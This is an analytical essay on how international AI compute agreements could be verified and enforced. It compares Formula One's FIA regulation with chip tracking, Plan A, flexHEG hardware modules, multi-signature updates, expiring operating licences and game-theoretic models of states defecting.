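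The requirement addresses a real weakness, since Megaspeed is an overseas cloud company of this kind. But a company that has sold its chips to smugglers can't run the tool on those chips. It would have to explain why the chips had stopped reporting, and the check depends on Nvidia's willingness to investigate that explanation. The announcement also doesn't cover other kinds of buyer or chips from other manufacturers.

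Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking chips would create new security flaws and impose heavy costs on trustworthy American firms without stopping the next DeepSeek. Hoefer would instead vet customers better and supervise resellers and cloud companies more closely. The smuggling cases partly support this approach, because the alleged schemes relied on front companies that better vetting might have exposed. But a regulator has good reason to use location checks as well, because vetting happens mostly before a sale and a location check can catch a buyer who passed vetting and then resold the chips.

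### The chips that Plan A would miss

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a much more ambitious scheme called Plan A. Under this agreement, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. Investigators would find the largest sites by their size and power use, and trace other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

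Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, reports that the plan's creators expect to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the same group, quotes the plan's own estimate that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal. The 98.5 per cent figure therefore looks like a rounded version of the pessimistic end of that range.

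That range is an 80 per cent interval, so the AI Futures Project sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips only a year before the deal. Chips count as hidden if the United States has no "unambiguous evidence" of them, though American intelligence might still have strong suspicions, as the FIA had about Ferrari.

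Astral Codex Ten also says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of *China's* chips under inspection. That doesn't follow from a range expressed as a share of the *world's* computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, apparently not counting smuggled chips. On those figures, hiding 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power would mean hiding about a quarter of China's, or about a sixth if smuggled chips are included. China's share may change before any deal, but American auditors would probably still miss far more than 1.5 per cent of its chips.

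Even if only 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power is unaccounted for, that is 15,000 of every million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about two days. The table applies the same share to larger stocks. The last row assumes that the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*.

| World stock in H100-equivalents | Hidden 1.5 per cent | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
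|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15,000 | 2 days | 5.3 years |
| 20.2 million (Epoch AI's estimate) | 303,000 | 2.3 hours | 97 days |
| 67 million (projection for the end of 2026) | 1 million | 42 minutes | 29 days |

These times are for a single organisation that controls all the hidden chips and can use them together at 40 per cent of their top speed. In practice, hidden chips would belong to different owners or sit in small, separate sites with slow connections, so most runs would take longer. A state that had planned its diversion would come closest to the figures in the table.

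The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips will stay hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The declared data centres would have about 66 times as much. The plan is to use that decade to make AI safe. The estimate holds only if the secret project does not obtain much better algorithms, which are far easier to smuggle than chips.

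### How much coverage is enough

The share of chips that a regime must cover depends on what it is meant to prevent. If the aim is to keep cheats well behind the declared developers, as in Plan A, the figure that matters is the hidden share of all chips. Covering 98 or 99 per cent could then be enough for several years.

If it wants to stop anyone from exceeding a fixed limit, the number of hidden chips matters more than their share. One H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Dividing the limit by that figure gives the number of hidden chips that could reach it within a year:

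| Limit | Hidden H100s that could reach it in a year | Coverage needed with 20.2 million chips | Coverage needed with 67 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 99.9996% | 99.9999% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 99.996% | 99.999% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 99.96% | 99.99% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Nobody has proposed a way to account for all but 80 of the world's AI chips. The limit of 10^27 FLOP is more realistic, but accounting for 98.5 per cent of chips, as in Plan A, would still leave nearly four times too many hidden at the smaller stock. The share that must be accounted for also rises as the stock grows. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds a year, about 27,000 hidden chips will be able to do next year what 80,000 can do now. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026)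 argues for this reason that hardware controls will not hold on their own, and suggests adding controls on who can use advanced models and for what.

Fitting sealed modules only to new chips would quickly raise the percentage of chips that have them, but all 20 million or more of the older chips would still exist without them. If every chip sold after a certain date had a module and the total stock kept growing at 3.3 times a year, sealed chips would make up 70 per cent of the stock after one year, 91 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three. They would pass 98.5 per cent after about three and a half years. An agreement that slowed chip production would also slow this rise.

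Inspectors therefore have to check the older chips too, starting with the large holdings. A company with 100,000 unsealed H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months, while 1,000 unconnected owners with 100 each could not unless they worked together. With a limit that high, sealed units could be useful once inspectors had accounted for every large holding and had good reason to believe no single party was hiding more than a few tens of thousands of chips. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a hidden project big enough to break the limit could fit in a few server racks, and the verifier would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence to find it.

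## Deciding who controls updates, shutdowns and penalties

Evidence of a broken seal or a hidden data centre is of little use unless somebody has the power to act on it. In Formula One, the FIA has that power. No comparable body exists for AI, and the states that would have to create one would also be the main suspects in any violation.

### A regulator that teams agree to obey

The FIA's authority comes from private agreements rather than public law, as the legal website Secjure points out. Under the FIA's *General Regulatory Provisions* (2026), anyone who takes part in the championship accepts the rules, the FIA's power to enforce them, and the jurisdiction of its stewards and courts. Sole suppliers, such as the maker of the standard ECU, also accept these terms.

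The FIA writes the rules in close consultation with the teams, according to Chatham House. The World Motor Sport Council has to approve every amendment. Most amendments also go through advisory committees and the F1 Commission, where teams have votes, but the FIA can skip those steps for safety reasons.

Technical directives are advisory under the 2026 provisions, which settle the old argument about whether they are binding. A directive can explain how the FIA interprets a rule, but it cannot add obligations, and the stewards and the FIA's courts decide what the rule means. The FIA can make some changes more quickly through the standard ECU, because new software can reach every car at the next race.

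When the FIA investigates a team, it can demand documents, enter the team's premises and copy data from the team's electronic devices. If the team withholds evidence without a good excuse, the judges may assume that the evidence would have counted against the team. The FIA has to prove a breach to the judges' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard higher than the balance of probability but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It does not normally have to prove intent.

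Penalties range from fines and closer monitoring to disqualification and suspension. A team that does not pay a fine on time cannot compete until it pays. Teams also help enforce the rules, and Chatham House notes that they readily report one another. A team filing a formal report pays €10,000 plus a €40,000 deposit, and loses the deposit if the FIA investigates and finds nothing to charge.

### Verdicts reached in private

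Rivals have less reason to accept a verdict when they cannot see how the FIA reached it. They never learned the terms of Ferrari's 2020 settlement. When Red Bull exceeded the limit on team spending in 2021, the FIA also settled, but it announced that the team would pay a $7 million fine and lose some of its aerodynamic testing, so rivals could judge whether the penalty was too lenient.

The 2026 provisions give the FIA full discretion over whether to publish a summary of any settlement, including the breach and the penalty. Nobody can appeal against its decision to settle. A team that reported the breach learns how the case ended but has no right to see the final charges.

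Secrecy would be harder to avoid in AI, where the evidence might include a company's research or a government's intelligence. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works for METR, which assesses risks from AI models, describes this problem in a recent METR assessment. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything they chose. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the material.

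Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would instead make nearly all AI research public. Anyone could see the training code and experimental results that a company's own researchers see, but not the model's weights or customers' data. Competitors could then spot a breach themselves, much as rival teams do. Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make rules far easier to enforce, but acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. The author expects to have to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors.

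### Several signatures for each update

No major state is likely to give a rival, or a single international official, as much control as the FIA has over the standard ECU. The proposals divide that control:

| Power | Formula One | Proposals for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the device's software | The FIA, through its supplier | Several states, each with its own signing key |
| Stopping the device | The FIA can exclude the car | Whoever signs operating licences, or either side under Plan A |
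| Judging a breach | Stewards, then the FIA's courts | Mostly each state for itself |
| Punishing a breach | Fines, disqualification, suspension | Retaliation by other states |

Petrie and Aarne explain how a flexHEG could require several parties to approve an update. The module checks the signatures on the new software against a list of authorised signers and counts each signer once. Under a "seven of ten" rule, it accepts the update if it has valid signatures from seven of the ten listed signers. A minor change, such as moving a limit within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole program. An update could also change the list of signers or the number required, so the parties would have to protect such updates especially well.

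The number of signatures required for a change determines who has a veto. If a change needs seven of ten signatures, a state that controls four can block it. If the state controls only three, the others can outvote it and, for example, slow down a type of chip that it uses more than they do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, so their basic design requires every member of a small group of "approvers" to sign each new rule. This protects each approver from the others, but new restrictions can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

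Vetoes create a further problem because updates have to expire. Otherwise, an owner could avoid a new rule by never installing it. If each version lasts three months and the approvers cannot agree on the next one, every chip would lock down, so any approver could extract concessions from the others by threatening a veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of approvers extend the existing version.

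If one signature is enough to extend a version, a state could publicly approve a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Attestation would reveal chips running the old version, unless the state claimed to have lost them. Requiring signatures from two of three approvers would stop any state from doing this alone, but any two could refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Another possible safeguard is to keep each approver's signing key inside a sealed device that numbers its signatures and refuses to sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

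### Operating licences that run out

An operating licence is a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time. The chip stops if no new licence arrives before the current one expires. A licence can also state the oldest software version it accepts, which forces owners to install updates. Delivering a licence doesn't require an internet connection, and a secure data centre could receive it through a one-way link that lets nothing out.

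Petrie and Aarne point out that if the module measures a licence's length in processor cycles rather than clock time, an owner could leave chips idle and save the unused cycles for later.

A long licence delays any shutdown. If a state leaves the agreement just after renewing its licences, its chips keep running until they expire. On the earlier assumptions about speed, 100,000 H100s could do this much computing in the meantime:

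| Licence length | Computing before the chips stop |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

Even a one-day licence allows more than three times the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The module's other rules would still apply until the licence expired, so the delay matters most if the agreement relies on licences alone or urgently needs a new rule. Short licences are also risky because a fault in the system that delivers them could stop every chip within a day.

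The number of signatures on a licence matters as much as its length. With three signers, the options are:

| Signatures required | Refusals that stop the chips | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. This would make shutdown harder to abuse, because no state could shut down another's chips on its own. But a state could also keep its own chips running even if the others objected, and licences would be easier to forge because a forger would need to fake only one state's.

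Under Plan A, by contrast, the chips would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, according to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. If that software is not ready in time, the plan would use cruder kill switches or make the data centres easy to stop in some other way.

The purpose is to make progress reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the AI Futures Project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. This could be done with kill switches, or by building new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. The American ones would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

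Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, without a global regulator. According to the summary, the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Even if the chips were destroyed, a country might still have copies of the models it had trained, and its researchers would remember what they had learned.

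### Reporting a breach or preventing it

Aarne and Petrie compare an AI agreement under which breaches are only reported with one in which the chips block prohibited work. The FIA uses both methods. The ECU blocks unapproved software, and inspectors report breaches it cannot prevent.

If an agreement relies only on reporting, a state can break the rules at any time, but the others find out quickly and can respond in kind. Because every country still has large amounts of unrestricted computing power, they could all begin prohibited training at once if the agreement collapsed.

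Chips that enforce the rules prevent a state from leaving the agreement suddenly. It would have to tamper with its chips or manufacture new ones without enforcement modules, which would give the others time to react. But the rules have to be simple enough for a chip to check, and a chip can't check whether somebody will misuse its output. The worst case is a software flaw that lets one state unlock all its chips while its rivals' chips still enforce the limits. That state could then refuse to sign the update that would unlock its rivals' chips.

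Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, because a cheat would find it harder to build a large lead. They make an exception for a breach that could bring decisive power or cause a catastrophe before anyone could respond. They do not think such a breach is plausible at present if checks are close to real time, because the cheat would have to succeed within hours.

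Mistakes also do more harm when the device acts by itself. A false shutdown immediately stops the work and cuts off any hospital or bank that depends on it, whereas a false report leads to an investigation. If a single alarm from a power monitor like Kimpson's could stop a chip, false alarms would constantly interrupt work in a large data centre.

The FIA can often delay a penalty without much harm. Under its 2026 provisions, a penalty that a team challenges does not normally take effect until the appeal is over. An AI regime that waited for an appeal would be too late to stop a training run that takes only hours or days, but if it acted first, it might shut down a data centre that had broken no rules.

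A hostile shutdown would be worse than a mistaken one. A state could halt a rival's data centres during a military crisis, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. The more a country's economy and armed forces relied on AI, the more a shutdown would resemble an attack.

A minimum mode that nobody can revoke would limit the damage. When its licence expired, a chip would slow down or accept only small jobs instead of stopping. The parties would have to set the minimum carefully, because a shutdown would achieve little if it were too generous and the owner would have hardly any protection if it were too low. Petrie and Aarne add that the authorities could not repair a security flaw in the minimum mode without the owners' cooperation.

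### Objections about liberty and sovereignty

The original idea for flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues credit to David Dalrymple (known as davidad), was partly a response to fears of surveillance. The chips would enforce agreed rules without reporting to any authority, and nobody would need to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also forbid later rules that undermined this privacy. Petrie and colleagues concluded that important parts of the idea were probably infeasible at first, both technically and politically. More recent proposals, including Plan A, rely on registers and inspections.

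In July 2026, Alexander replied to critics who had called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" by comparing its rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance, but most people outside the trade hardly notice. Plan A would mainly affect chip factories, data centres and companies buying chips that cost around $40,000 each. Alexander estimates that it would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th.

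Alexander accepts that Plan A would mean a real loss of freedom. It would ban the training of new models with publicly downloadable weights after 2030, and might tax phones and computers if enough were produced for somebody to train a frontier model on them. In return, it is meant to spread power by publishing research and sharing computing capacity. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the parts that concentrate power without those that spread it.

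The comparison with medicines is a fairly good response to the complaint about surveillance, but it doesn't cover the power to shut down data centres, because no foreign government can close an American factory that makes Xanax.

NVIDIA objects to the shutdown power in particular, arguing that a built-in kill switch is a "permanent flaw" that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 with a built-in government backdoor. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the backdoor's existence damaged confidence in the system.

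Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist, but its warning about a single point of failure is sound. Requiring several signatures prevents anyone from controlling every chip with one stolen key. The chips would still depend on receiving a licence, however, and an attacker who could not forge one might still be able to block it. Nvidia's objection to secret controls applies less to flexHEG, because its developers would publish the design and users would know what it could do.

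Dodge and Hochberg (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. They argue that counting and capping weapons does not work for a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors, who edited the text.

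They are right that an inventory of chips cannot show what the chips are used for, and sealed hardware would not solve that problem either. But they go too far in saying that computing time cannot be inspected or capped. Power probes and network taps can measure it, even if those methods are not ready for a treaty. Their own alternative also depends on hardware, because they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. They admit that some of this still gets through today's controls, so better ways to track chips would help both their policy and a treaty.

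Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as a deal that should benefit each side even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat. But a deal also needs governments willing to enforce it. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act.

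The same difficulty underlies the objection that Plan A can verify computing but not how people behave. Somebody has to decide whether missing chips are an accounting error or part of a secret project. Officials may be too deferential to the companies they regulate, and a leader may dismiss a warning because acting on it would be embarrassing. Plan A's answer is that cheating would be futile, since the rival could destroy whatever the cheat had gained. That should deter deliberate cheating, but it does not stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence to suit themselves.

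The FIA reduces this risk by setting the standard of proof before a case begins and letting teams appeal to a separate court. States could agree in advance what evidence would trigger an inspection, a suspension or a shutdown, but they would still have to carry out any penalty themselves.

American law might also prevent a president from making the necessary promises. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property and constitutional claims. A president could not simply order those companies to let China switch off their computers, whereas a Formula One team can accept the FIA's rules by signing an entry form.

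### The authority that exists in late 2026

The US government has more power over AI hardware than any other body, mainly through export controls. According to Alexander, the rules it adopted in January 2026 for selling certain chips to China require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and certify the physical security of their customers' customers. The Chip Security Act would add location checks.

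In June the government used export controls against AI models too. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Alexander says the government feared that one of them, Claude Fable, could help hackers and terrorists, and that it let the model return after Anthropic promised more safeguards.

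An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Companies therefore cannot check whether the government treats them all alike, which is the same problem Ferrari's rivals faced.

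In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international body called the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. Neither the American controls nor the Chinese proposal lets one country inspect or stop the other's data centres. The American controls could help the United States enforce its side of an agreement, but China has no reason to accept them as neutral.

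### Why a state might leave when a team would not

A Formula One team that loses a championship starts the next season on zero points, like every other team. The FIA can strip a cheating team of its win, and a team that leaves has nowhere comparable to race. A state that falls behind in AI, however, may not get another chance. Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI, so a small lead could keep growing until it threatened the loser's security, and no court could take that lead away.

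Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. They give a value of 1 to staying in an agreement that both sides obey, and a value of 0 to losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. Leaving is worth less than staying if:

V × (1 − c) × p < 1

V is the value of winning, c is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first side to defect wins the race. If V is 1.5 and c is 10 per cent, a state would gain by defecting only if p were above 74 per cent. If V is 2, that threshold falls to 56 per cent, and c would have to be about a third to raise it to 75 per cent.

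The model helps to explain why they favour reporting. If quick detection keeps the first defector's chance of winning at 60 per cent, defecting is worth 0.81 and the state should stay. A secret flaw in its rivals' enforcement hardware that raises that chance to 90 per cent would make defecting worth 1.22, so the state should leave.

These results depend on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, defecting is worth 0.95 in the original model. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the figure rises to 1.03, just enough to make defecting worthwhile.

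Suspicion can also break an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep. If the first state to defect has a 60 per cent chance of winning, defecting first is worth 0.81, while waiting and letting the rival defect first leaves a 40 per cent chance, worth 0.54. A state therefore does better to defect first if it believes its rival is more than about 41 per cent likely to defect. Private verdicts are more dangerous here than in Formula One, because a state that doubts a finding of compliance may defect before its rival does.

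The leading country may also have little reason to join. With the value of winning still at 1.5, a state that gave itself an 80 per cent chance of winning the race would prefer an equal agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to encourage the leader to join. The FIA rarely has to bargain like this, because even the fastest team needs other teams to race against.
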